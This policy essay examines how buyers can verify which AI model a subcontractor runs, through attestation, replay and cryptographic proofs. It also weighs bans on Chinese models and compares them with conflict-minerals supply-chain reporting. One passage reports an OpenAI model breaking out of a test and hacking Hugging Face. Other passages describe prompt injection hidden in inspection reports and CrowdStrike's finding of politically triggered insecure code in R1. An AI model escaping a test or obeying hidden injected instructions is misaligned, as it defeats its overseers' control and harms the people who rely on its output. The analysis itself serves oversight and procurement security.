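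In the vehicle-records chain, the vendor is best placed to try this. It writes the prompts, and if the host claims to serve an open-weight Llama, the vendor can download the same file. It may not need the host's help, because sampling at temperature zero uses no random numbers and so there is no seed to share. *DiFR* reports spot checks of several commercial Llama services done this way. The software subcontractor one tier up would struggle, because it doesn't know the vendor's hidden instructions. For a closed model such as GPT or Claude, only the developer or someone it trusts with the weights could do the replay.

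A second version, Activation-DiFR, has the host send a compressed snapshot of the model's internal numbers with each reply. It detected four-bit compression from two word fragments and needs no shared seed. However, the snapshot shows only that the promised model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A host that substitutes a cheaper model gains nothing by also running the expensive one to create the snapshot. But a host hiding a restricted model may have other motives, such as quality, so it might write the summary with R1 and then pass it through Llama to create the snapshot. Token-DiFR should catch this because Llama would have produced different words from the same seed.

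Replay could also work for secret weights if it were done somewhere both sides trust. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the network traffic of AI machines and rerunning random samples in a facility with no outside connections, partly to check that a company deploys only approved models. The plan is meant for much higher stakes than vehicle maintenance, but a government laboratory could run a smaller version for defence suppliers.

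### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Cryptographic proofs let a customer check which model ran without trusting a chip or holding a copy of the model. The host first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that, like a digest, fixes the weights without revealing them. With each reply, the host supplies a proof that the committed weights, applied to that prompt, produce that reply. To check this, the customer needs only the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof.

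It may seem odd that anyone could check billions of multiplications without repeating them. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers, or matrices, and a simple trick from the 1970s, Freivalds' check, shows why a shortcut exists. Suppose the host claims that

| W | × | X | = | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | | 5 6 | | 19 22 |
| 3 4 | | 7 8 | | 43 50 |

The checker picks random multipliers for the rows, say 1 and 2, and adds up the weighted rows of Y: 19 + 2 × 43 = 105 and 22 + 2 × 50 = 122. Doing the same to W gives 7 and 10. Using those as the multipliers for the rows of X gives 7 × 5 + 10 × 7 = 105 and 7 × 6 + 10 × 8 = 122, so the claim holds. If the host had written 51 instead of 50, the second total for Y would be 124 and the check would fail. A host that doesn't know the multipliers in advance can get a wrong answer past the check only by luck. For matrices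 with thousands of rows, the check takes a tiny fraction of the work of multiplying them.

In this example, the checker can see W. Modern proof systems allow a similar check when W is hidden, and can link thousands of such steps from the prompt to the reply. A proof is "zero-knowledge" if it reveals nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

The proofs use exact whole numbers, while GPUs use rounded decimals whose last digits vary from run to run. Most systems therefore prove that an integer version of the model ran, which does not always write what the original would. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The figure was about 85% for a much smaller model in *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026). But Solberg's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage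 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so customers might not notice much difference.

Because of this gap, a buyer needs the host to serve the integer version. If the host serves the ordinary Llama and tries to prove the integer one, the two will soon produce different words, and even an honest host will be unable to produce a proof for the summary it delivered.

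Proofs have quickly become faster to produce but still take much longer than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a system from 2024, at 388 seconds for one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg's system proves a sequence of 4,096 text fragments from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same text. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The system isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so it suits open-weight models. A forty-page inspection report would probably exceed the longest sequence tested, 16,384 fragments.

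FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, handles a much larger model and keeps the weights secret. Solberg describes it proving output from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, with proofs of about 19 megabytes. By default, each proof covers one word fragment, and an optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an ordinary deployment takes to read the same text. FlashProve also proves an integer version of the model, and Solberg notes that this version's output differed from the original's at 7% to 9% of fragment positions.

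Song's *FlashProve-Next*, which despite its name is the work of an independent researcher, changes what the host proves. The host can serve its normal model at normal precision, instead of an integer version, while recording intermediate results. It later commits to the whole record, and a random draw then decides which blocks of the computation it must prove. The proof of each block starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors do not build up from one block to the next, and it allows for the small error that honest rounding could cause within a block.

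By default, the scheme is designed to catch replies in which at least half of the computation, or half of the chosen words, is wrong. If half the blocks are bad, the chance that k random samples miss them all is (1/2)^k, or about one in a million for 20 samples. Song uses far more samples, partly because a host could keep redrawing them until they missed the bad blocks. A host that ran R1 throughout would fail, but one that used R1 for slightly under half the words of every summary could pass, so the default threshold is too loose for a ban on any use. Lowering it to a tenth would multiply the proving work by about 6.6.

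Proving a reply this way is still slow. For a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, it took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as writing the reply. Song proposes proving about 1% of replies, chosen at random after the host has committed to all of them, which would roughly double the total computing needed. A host that used R1 for 300 summaries would then have about a 95% chance of being asked for at least one proof it couldn't produce. If it used R1 for only ten, the chance would be less than 10%. Song has yet to prove full replies from a secret model with 30 billion parameters or more.

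Checking only a random sample of a computation is riskier when the host is not trying to save money. Lim and Yong proved five of the 163 pieces of a computation by Llama-2-70B in 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds and did not require the model's weights. They calculate that their random draw would include any given false piece less than 2% of the time. A host that skips most of the work leaves many false pieces, but a host that runs Llama honestly would leave very few if it could find a single step to falsify that produces R1's answer.

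Even a perfect proof identifies only a set of weights. As Lim and Yong point out, a commitment does not link those weights to a marketing name, so someone still has to establish that they belong to an approved model.

### Comparing the methods in 2026

| | Hardware attestation | Replay with Token-DiFR | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer trusts | The chip makers, the server's code and the data centre's physical security | Its own copy of the model and its calibration | The mathematics and the proof software |
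| Extra work for the host | About 1–3% if well configured, 30–40% on unmodified software | Almost none | 41–50 times serving time for Sable, 71–93 times reading time for FlashProve |
| Work for the checker | Comparing a few short codes | One pass through the model for each reply it samples | 19 seconds for Sable on a 4,096-fragment sequence |
| Hardware | Recent Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs | Anything that runs the model, ideally the same GPU type as the host's | A high-end GPU and a great deal of ordinary memory |
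| Secret weights | Yes, with a trusted source for the approved digest | Only if the developer or a sealed facility does the replay | Yes, if the proof is zero-knowledge |
| Availability | Commercial cloud services | Open-source software | Prototypes and one early product |

Hardware attestation is the only one of these methods that a host could sensibly apply to every summary today. Bicakci notes that Microsoft's Azure already offers a language-model service inside Intel TDX, with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system instructions. Chantasantitam and colleagues report that Google's cloud also supports confidential GPUs. Hosts mostly adopt these machines to keep customers' data private, so a buyer who wants attestation for another reason may find the equipment already in place.

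Replay is ready for use with open-weight models. *DiFR*'s software works with an unmodified version of vLLM, a popular inference server. CommitLLM, a related protocol from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, has hosts commit to their computations while serving open-weight models on ordinary GPUs, so that an auditor can check those computations later.

Cryptographic proofs are further from routine use. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* covers the August 2026 launch of Attestable, a start-up with $20 million in seed funding. Attestable's product handled up to 16,000 fragments, and the company labelled its benchmarks alpha results from a single H100. Large developers have their own reasons to keep investing in these proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic publicly committed to a prototype of provable inference, which would tie outputs to specific weights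 and help reveal tampering by insiders.

A buyer could combine the two cheaper methods so that each covers a weakness in the other. A host with a stolen signing key can forge a report that it ran Llama, but the host's summaries must still match Llama's output from the same seed. If the vendor replays one summary in a hundred, it would probably detect the forgery soon. For a secret model, the developer would have to do the replaying.

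The FASCSA clauses don't require any of this evidence, and no government has published a list of approved model digests. A vendor that buys from a large cloud company could still ask for an attestation report now, though it is unclear whether the report would be useful to an agency three contracts away.

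## The case for restricting fewer uses instead of checking every supplier

Contractors, open-source advocates and some legal critics argue that checking every supplier costs more than the protection is worth, and that governments should restrict fewer uses instead. Certification, outside testing and technical proof all cost money, and most of the suppliers who pay for them won't be using restricted models. The cost also grows with each tier. If a prime contractor has 20 subcontractors, each with ten software vendors that each use three hosted AI services, a ban covering every tier requires 600 separate checks of which model is running.

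Many of these critics sell AI models or depend on them. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, was still pressing lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026). Newcomer reports that more than 200 startups and investors have formed a "Little Tech Alliance" to oppose a ban on Chinese models. In an article for the Atlantic Council, the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras quotes a July letter from the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other signatories, who said that losing these models would "function as a tax on intelligence". Nearly half of the founders who answered a Y Combinator survey used open-weight models in their products.

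Contractors have a more practical complaint. GSA's draft clause would give a contractor 30 days after winning a contract to certify whether a model had been set up to comply with foreign laws or policies. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, replies in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that developers typically don't share this information with customers. It adds that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control" and can't make developers share it.

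In Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout*, a senior government official said that vendors had long had the upper hand in new technology, and that access to federal markets now "requires transparency". The government may be able to get answers from a large developer that wants its business, but the summarising vendor in the vehicle-records chain has no such leverage.

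### Models that run on domestic machines

The critics' main technical argument is that an open-weight model sends nothing to its developer when someone else runs it. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, calls this a meaningful benefit for companies with sensitive data, though running the model themselves leaves them responsible for securing the system. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that these models let organisations "control their own data". Its signatories include Amazon, Google, OpenAI, DoorDash and Palantir.

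If the host in the vehicle-records chain runs DeepSeek's R1 on machines in Ohio, DeepSeek never sees an inspection report and can't change the host's copy of the weights. In that respect R1 carries less of the risk that the D.C. Circuit saw in Anthropic's continuing control over Claude.

A former State Department official accepts most of this in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, but argues that a model keeps the behaviour trained into its weights wherever it runs. The essay cites five reports by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on Chinese models. When CAISI asked for help with hacking and online scams, one DeepSeek model never refused, while comparable American models almost always did. Chinese models also repeated Communist Party positions and were more susceptible to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that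 the model reads.

These findings matter to different people. A model that helps scammers is a danger to the public, but mechanics won't use the summariser for scams. Prompt injection threatens the agency more directly, because someone who could hide an instruction in an inspection report might get the summariser to leave out a cracked axle.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the most detailed experiment on this question. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the original R1 weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results. It wrote 50 programming tasks and began each with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". It then added phrases unrelated to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", to make 121 variations, including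 one with nothing added. Each model received every task five times in every variation, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

Another language model scored the resulting code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person independently rated 85 of the replies to check the scores, and the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With nothing added to the instruction, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 gave 250 replies to each variation, so the number of vulnerable replies rose from about 48 to 68. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

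Some of this could be luck. Among 120 comparisons with the baseline, about six would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't describe a correction for this. But chance results would be scattered across the list, whereas the effects CrowdStrike highlights all involve subjects the Chinese government censors. The judge's errors probably don't explain the pattern either, unless it made more errors when the code mentioned Tibet.

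CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training gave the model negative associations with certain words, which affected its other output. It also expects that models from other countries may have similar biases with different triggers.

The experiment shows that hosting R1 in Ohio would not remove every risk. A buyer might also miss the problem, because the higher rate of vulnerable code would not appear in tests that never mentioned a sensitive subject. The House Homeland Security Committee similarly warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect how Chinese models differ. Still, the records system is unlikely to mention Tibet, and 19% of R1's code was vulnerable even when the prompt mentioned no sensitive subject. CrowdStrike found that newer models wrote more secure code on average, so a ban could make software less secure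 if it pushed a contractor from a new Chinese model to an old American one.

### Restrictions that follow a company or a dispute

Critics also object that governments restrict models because of who made them, and sometimes because of a quarrel with the maker. Claude is their best example. The Pentagon restricted it after Anthropic refused a contract term, and later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. One contracting source told Washington Technology that companies feared "contractual retribution" if they were not "in lockstep" with the administration's priorities.

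The security case for restricting Chinese models is stronger, but commercial motives also play a part. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (July 2026) expected the administration to put more Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist "to protect investment in American frontier AI models". Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it "a clear abuse of these laws" to use national security powers to defend an American company's intellectual property. The essay proposes taking such complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can already block imports that infringe patents, copyright or trade secrets.

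The essay also describes an incident in which a model's country of origin was a poor guide to risk. An OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, the American site that hosts open models. Hugging Face asked another American model to help analyse the attack, but that model's safeguards blocked the request as hacking. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own machines. An equally capable American open-weight model might have done just as well, so the incident supports the use of open-weight models more than the use of Chinese models in particular.

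Supporters of broad bans can point to a joint advisory from September 2026 by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of word fragments from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The technique, called distillation, trains one model on another's answers. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying these campaigns "form the core" of the companies' development strategy.

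If the agencies are right, the restrictions respond to more than one company's grievance. But the NSA's title describes the advisory as being about "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies". That accusation concerns how Chinese companies built their models, and it doesn't establish that a downloaded copy endangers the person running it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports one possible connection, a warning from White House science adviser Michael Kratsios that distillation can strip away a model's guardrails. But a laboratory can test for missing guardrails directly, as CAISI did, whether or not the developer copied another company's model.

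A better argument for considering who made a model is that some governments can force companies to cooperate. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites the 2024 US ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The Commerce Department decided that Russian law made the software an unacceptable risk regardless of how well it worked. But antivirus software has deep access to a customer's computer and receives constant updates from its maker. A downloaded model has neither by default, so the comparison fits DeepSeek's app better than a downloaded copy of R1.

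The House committees also worry about dependence. They write that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks because it acted too late. They argue that altered copies of AI models are far harder to trace than that equipment and can take months to replace. The argument is weaker for a company that knows which models it runs. DoorDash, for example, expected to switch most of its uses almost immediately. Licences may also require a company to deal with the developer. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to hosted models and have revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

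### What counts as use

Broad bans are hard to apply to borderline uses. Soon after the Pentagon's designation, an industry source told Washington Technology that companies might use Anthropic to test a product's security or review its code, but "not in the final product." Labrynth, which automates permit applications, moved its customers' products from Claude to Google's Gemini. Its own programmers still used Claude, and its head of product worried that a federal mandate might stop them.

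The later contract clauses settled part of this by prohibiting use "in performing" a contract. Several ordinary cases remain difficult:

| What a supplier does | Does a ban on use in performing a contract cover it? |
|---|---|
| An engineer has Claude review code written for the agency | Probably, even though Claude wrote none of it |
| A company tests its standard software with Claude, then sells the agency a copy | Unclear, because the testing served every customer |
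| A vendor tries R1 on invented reports before choosing Llama | Probably not, if the trial is separate from the contract |
| A security team uses GLM 5.2 to investigate a break-in on a network that holds the agency's reports | Unclear, because it protects the contract work and the rest of the business |

BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) objects that the GSA draft has no explicit exception for trials like the one with R1. BSA argues that without such an exception, companies may have to stop comparing models or stop selling through GSA's main purchasing programme.

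None of these uses would normally leave a trace in what the agency receives, so the agency would have to rely on suppliers' certifications. Honest companies would give up a useful tool that dishonest ones could keep using with little risk.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues against a narrow ban because code written for a startup may later reach a defence contractor. This could easily happen, since the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have both offered models from Zhipu. But the contractor can inspect code without knowing what wrote it, and CrowdStrike's baseline results suggest that it should do so anyway. Inspection would be less reliable against a model trained to plant subtle flaws.

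### What counts as a derived model

Lawmakers also have to define how far a ban extends to versions of a model that others have modified. BSA complains of "hidden lineage" because developers routinely retrain, shrink and relabel open models, and the paperwork often doesn't record the original model. BSA says the GSA draft never defines how far back a contractor must trace a model's history or how much foreign influence is too much.

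BSA goes too far when it calls compliance impossible. It acknowledges that traces of a model's ancestry persist in the weights, and lineage tests such as Stemma already detect many altered models. Its point about the missing standard is stronger. A test can show that Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2.5, but it can't settle whether a model still counts as Chinese when about three-quarters of its computing came from an American company.

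Lawmakers could set a threshold, for example on the share of computing that came from the restricted developer. This would be simple to write down, but it could miss the behaviour that worries supporters of a ban. CrowdStrike also tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. It showed much the same biases as R1, often more strongly, even though Meta had done the great bulk of the training. This supports the House committees' claim that renamed and adapted models still carry "the original model's training and behavior".

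A ban on DeepSeek's work covers that Llama model, but the law is less clear if an American startup trains its own model on R1's answers. The open letter that Microsoft published defends distillation as a widely used technique and asks policymakers not to confuse it with theft.

A rule that treated every model trained on a restricted model's output as derived from that model would have strange results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on their models' answers. If they are right, the rule would count some Chinese models as derived from Claude. AI-written text is also so common on the internet that almost any new model will have learned from some restricted model's output. A workable rule would need to cover only deliberate training on a large number of answers, and the evidence for that is usually in the developer's own records.

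### Bans limited to sensitive functions

Supporters and critics of bans are closer on which uses to restrict than their public statements suggest. Smalley reports that the House committees' proposed ban covers only federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, so most private companies could keep using Chinese models. Schnapper-Casteras would let the government refuse to buy particular models, or prefer American ones, without telling private companies which models to use.

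The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wants to narrow the rules within federal contracts as well. It proposes that GSA's data-protection clause exclude AI tools that employees use to draft, research or write code, as long as the contract doesn't require delivery of an AI capability and the government hasn't specified a tool. The same exclusion could limit a ban on particular models. The engineer could then have Claude review code, but the summariser would still be covered because it is part of the system the agency receives.

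The summariser's model would still be running at tier four, and someone would still have to verify it. A narrower ban therefore reduces the number of systems to check without making any of them easier to check. But it drops the uses that leave the least evidence, so the agency would give up little it could have enforced.

The Coalition also asks for a safe harbour, so that a contractor isn't liable when a model's developer refuses to cooperate, and asks that contractors be required to make only commercially reasonable efforts. These changes would protect honest subcontractors, but they could also protect a vendor that prefers not to know, unless the contractor had to report each refusal and the agency could then reject the product.

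### Security requirements for any model

BSA would permit foreign open-weight models that meet the government's security and data-protection rules. The two Just Security essays both want safety testing for models from every country, though they expect very different results. *Regulate, Don't Ban* would admit Chinese models that pass tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would also measure prompt injection, hidden backdoors and political alignment, and doubts that any current Chinese model would come close to passing. It estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing programme at CAISI.

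This approach may require identifying the model, depending on what the government tests. If a laboratory approves a particular set of weights, the buyer has to confirm that the host is running those weights and not a retrained version. This is the same problem as enforcing a ban, although a published digest of each approved file would help.

If the rules instead apply to the finished service, a buyer can check many of them without knowing the model's name. It can inspect where the text goes and who can read it, and plant hidden instructions in sample reports to see whether the summariser follows them. CrowdStrike recommends testing AI tools in the setting where a company will use them. Such tests can still miss behaviour that only a rare trigger causes, and a host could change the model the day after the service passes, so the buyer would need to repeat the tests.

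A safety standard also wouldn't resolve the dispute over Claude, because the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's control over the model. A contract could address that concern more directly by requiring any developer to keep an agreed version available, unchanged, for a fixed period.

### Models supplied by the buyer

BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) points out that business software often lets customers bring their own AI model. BSA presents this as customer choice, but it could also help an agency enforce a ban. The agency would download an approved model, check its digest and run it in its own cloud account. The vendor's software would send each inspection report to that model and turn the reply into a finished summary.

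This changes the vehicle-records chain more than the other proposals do, because the agency replaces the unknown host at tier four and no longer has to ask which model is running there. It still has to check that the vendor isn't also sending reports to another model, which it could do by comparing the summaries it receives with the replies in its own logs. The comparison is less useful if the vendor's software heavily rewrites those replies.

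The agency would also take on the host's work, including security and maintenance, and pay for the chips. Some vendors would refuse because the agency could read the instructions they send to the model, and others would have to adapt software they had tuned for a different model. For a contract with one or two sensitive AI functions, this arrangement may cost less than tracing every host. An agency that buys hundreds of AI products would probably find it practical only for the few that handle its most sensitive data.

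## What conflict-minerals reporting shows about declarations by distant suppliers

Few agencies will supply their own model for every product they buy. For the other products, they will depend on questions that each supplier passes to the next. American manufacturers have long used this method to trace minerals. Since 2014, more than a thousand companies a year have reported on where the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products came from, and on whether the trade helped pay for war in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC). Their filings are public, so anyone can check how often the companies got answers.

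### What section 1502 requires

Armed groups in eastern Congo make money from mines, for example by taxing miners on their way in. In 2010 Congress tried to reduce that income through section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, adopted the detailed rule in 2012. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how a company complies:

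1. It decides whether any of the four minerals is necessary to a product that it makes or pays someone else to make.
2. It conducts a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" in good faith. The company can rely on its suppliers' statements if they are reasonably reliable and identify the facilities that processed the minerals.
3. If the minerals may have come from the DRC or its nine neighbours, and not from scrap, it carries out due diligence. This means tracing their source and chain of custody and asking whether armed groups benefited.
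4. It files a short form with the SEC and, if due diligence leaves the possibility open, a longer conflict minerals report.

The law does not forbid buying conflict minerals. Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that discovers it has funded an armed group only has to report it. Suppliers therefore have less reason to lie than they would under a ban on an AI model.

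The SEC's original rule also required a company that could not clear a product to state, in its report and on its website, that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". Manufacturers sued, and in April 2014 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the rule but struck down this labeling requirement. It held that forcing companies to make this statement about themselves violated their First Amendment right to free speech. The ruling probably does not threaten a contractor's certification to the Pentagon, because that certification is a condition of a sale. But a law that made every company label its products "not found to be free of Chinese AI" could meet the same objection.

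The SEC barely enforces what remains of the rule. In April 2017 its staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped due diligence and the longer report. *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*, a note by the law firm Skadden on Mondaq, says this position remains in place, but companies must still conduct the country-of-origin inquiry. The staff's view does not bind the commissioners, who could still bring a case.

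Most companies have kept filing the full report anyway, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End*. The glassmaker Corning, for example, filed one for 2025. One industry representative told GAO that companies keep reporting because they face market pressure and fear losing business. So companies can keep reporting after enforcement ends, at least if they are large and have reputations to protect.

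### What the filings contain

GAO read a random sample of filings every year. For 2023 it drew 100 of the 1,017 that companies submitted, which gives estimates accurate to within about ten percentage points. These are the results of the country-of-origin inquiry in selected years:

| What companies concluded | 2014 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals may have come from the DRC or its neighbours | 4% | 29% | 38% | 42% | 35% | 47% |
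| Minerals did not come from there | 24% | 19% | 17% | 16% | 12% | 15% |
| Could not tell | 67% | 42% | 27% | 29% | 41% | 33% |

The remaining companies used scrap or gave no clear answer. GAO leaves 2014 out of its comparisons because companies were filing for the first time. Since 2015, the share of companies reaching some conclusion has risen from 49% to 63%, and almost all of the rise came from companies that learned their minerals might be from the region.

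Many companies that carried out due diligence on doubtful cases still could not determine where their minerals came from. GAO found that this was true of 44% of those filing in 2020. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the 2022 filings put the figure at 53%, and in 2023 it was 62%. Some of the increase may be sampling error, but there is no sign of improvement. The share of filers that carried out due diligence rose from an estimated 79% in 2015, according to GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016), to 94% in 2023.

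Further investigation seems to have made some companies less certain about where their minerals came from. In 2023, 15% of companies said after their initial inquiry that their minerals did not come from the region. No company said this after due diligence, although at least some of that 15% must have carried it out.

No company in the sample reported that its minerals had benefited armed groups. About 15% of those that performed due diligence said they knew theirs had not. At the time, UN investigators were documenting armed groups that profited from the trade, so some of the companies that didn't know were probably buying from them. An agency could face the same problem with AI if it collected a thousand forms from suppliers and every one was marked "no" or "don't know".

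In *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, Kim and Davis (2016) of the University of Michigan examined what distinguishes companies that can vouch for their supply chains from those that cannot. According to Journalist's Resource's *Conflict Minerals* (2016), they analysed every report from 2014 and 2015, about 1,300 a year. They compared the results with each company's complexity, leverage over suppliers, supply chain intricacy and public profile. Companies with large, widely dispersed supply chains were less likely to declare their products conflict free.

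*80% Of Companies Don't Know If Their Products Contain Conflict Minerals*, a later article by Kim and Davis (2017), gives a higher figure than GAO's 67% for the first year. The two teams probably counted different statements in the reports, but in both counts a clear majority of companies could not say.

Lack of effort is another possible explanation. *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains* (Sarfaty, 2015) found strong due diligence at only about 7% of companies in the first year's reports. But lack of effort can't fully explain the results, because the share of companies doing due diligence rose while the share getting answers from it did not. The filings point to the difficulty of questioning distant suppliers.

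About 95% of companies in the 2023 sample surveyed their suppliers, and 93% of those used the same questionnaire, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template. Conflict-minerals reporting therefore already has a common form, which would have helped contractors who faced competing requests about Claude. Even so, 42% of the companies that ran a survey did not hear back from every supplier, and 43% of all companies in the sample reported incomplete or inaccurate replies.

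Some of these failures could easily happen with AI declarations too. Some distributors refused to answer because they were not the manufacturer, and a company that resells a summarising service could give the same excuse. Other suppliers described everything they sold, whether or not the customer had bought it. A vendor that answered this way might report Claude because its marketing staff use it, even though the agency's summaries come from Llama.

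### Effects in eastern Congo

GAO also tested whether the rule reduced violence. It used monthly records of violent events from July 2004 to December 2022 to compare territories in eastern Congo that the law was likely to affect most with others nearby. GAO controlled for lasting differences between territories and for changing conditions such as mineral prices and rainfall.

GAO found no reduction in violence, which instead spread around small gold mines. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month rose by between 43% and 95%. GAO suggests that armed groups turned to gold partly because it is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three minerals. The SEC disputed parts of the method. GAO also counted a territory as affected partly if it lay in a province where Congo's president had banned mining for six months from September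 2010, so the ban may have caused some of the increase.

The shift to gold is still a warning for anyone restricting AI models. If buyers check invoices and network traffic, a supplier that wants to use a restricted model has a reason to avoid traceable online services and instead download the model and run it under another name.

Some companies stopped buying from the region. In June 2026 the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule, and quoted a Rwandan minister's complaint that it had produced an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one. Prime contractors are reacting similarly when they demand that Anthropic products be removed completely, even from work the ban doesn't cover.

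The letter also cites a 2015 news report's estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance. That is roughly $540,000 and 4,500 hours for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014. A bill to repeal section 1502, U.S. Congress' *To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to repeal certain disclosure* (2026), came out of committee in March.

The reporting had some benefits. Industry representatives told GAO that it made companies aware of their supply chains and gave them a reason to press suppliers. A 2020 study that GAO cites found that households near mines with tracing schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers, though they did not feel safer.

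### Why the industry audits smelters

A phone maker is many contracts away from a mine. Between them, a smelter turns ore from many places into metal. Once the smelter has mixed several batches, nobody can tell by looking at the metal which mine it came from, so the smelter is the last practical place to check.

Smelters are also few compared with mines and manufacturers. A Congolese official estimated that the country has between 4,000 and 5,000 mines for the four minerals, and thousands of manufacturers use the metals. According to Kim and Davis, Apple works with at least 200 suppliers and 242 smelters and refineries. GAO calls these facilities a "choke point".

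When smelters are audited, a manufacturer no longer needs every supplier to judge whether a distant mine is free of armed groups. It needs only the names of the smelters, which it can look up on a list. Every company that buys a smelter's metal can rely on the same audit.

The best-known list comes from the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP), run by an industry body called the Responsible Minerals Initiative. Independent assessors review a smelter's management processes and sourcing practices, and RMAP lists the smelter as conformant if it meets the programme's standard. In 2023, about 79% of companies used data from RMAP or a similar programme, and one company told GAO that it had removed every non-conformant smelter from its supply chain.

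The smelter needs its own evidence of where ore came from. Under the "bag-and-tag" method, workers at an approved mine bag the ore and attach a numbered tag, which stays with the bag until export. The smelter can then show the tag records to its auditor.

However, the SEC rule doesn't apply to many of the companies that buy directly from smelters, and some smelters have cited this as a reason to leave the audit programmes. Smelters also treat their sources as trade secrets, so some audit programmes tell manufacturers only whether a smelter buys from high-risk or low-risk countries, or publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. As a result, a manufacturer can know that its smelter passed the audit without knowing where the metal came from.

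### Smuggled coltan with clean papers

The mines around Rubaya, in eastern Congo, produce about 15% of the world's coltan, the ore that contains tantalum. M23, an armed group backed by Rwanda, had seized them by April 2024. The group earns roughly $800,000 a month from illegal taxes on the trade, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Conflict coltan from M23-controlled mines laundered through Rwanda's ITSCI scheme*.

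Global Witness spent a year following this ore for *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan* (2026). It identified seven companies that shipped 85% of Rwanda's coltan exports and concluded from interviews with smugglers that at least five of them bought conflict ore. They sold it through middlemen to smelters in China and Kazakhstan.

Global Witness's own summary, in allAfrica's *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (2026), describes how smuggled ore gets a false origin. UN experts estimate that smugglers have moved more than 120 tonnes a month from Rubaya into Rwanda since April 2024. Traders there often mix it with local ore. Much of it then seems to leave the country with papers that describe it as Rwandan, issued by ITSCI, the most widely used tracing scheme. Global Witness says the Responsible Minerals Initiative's audits of smelters failed to detect any of this.

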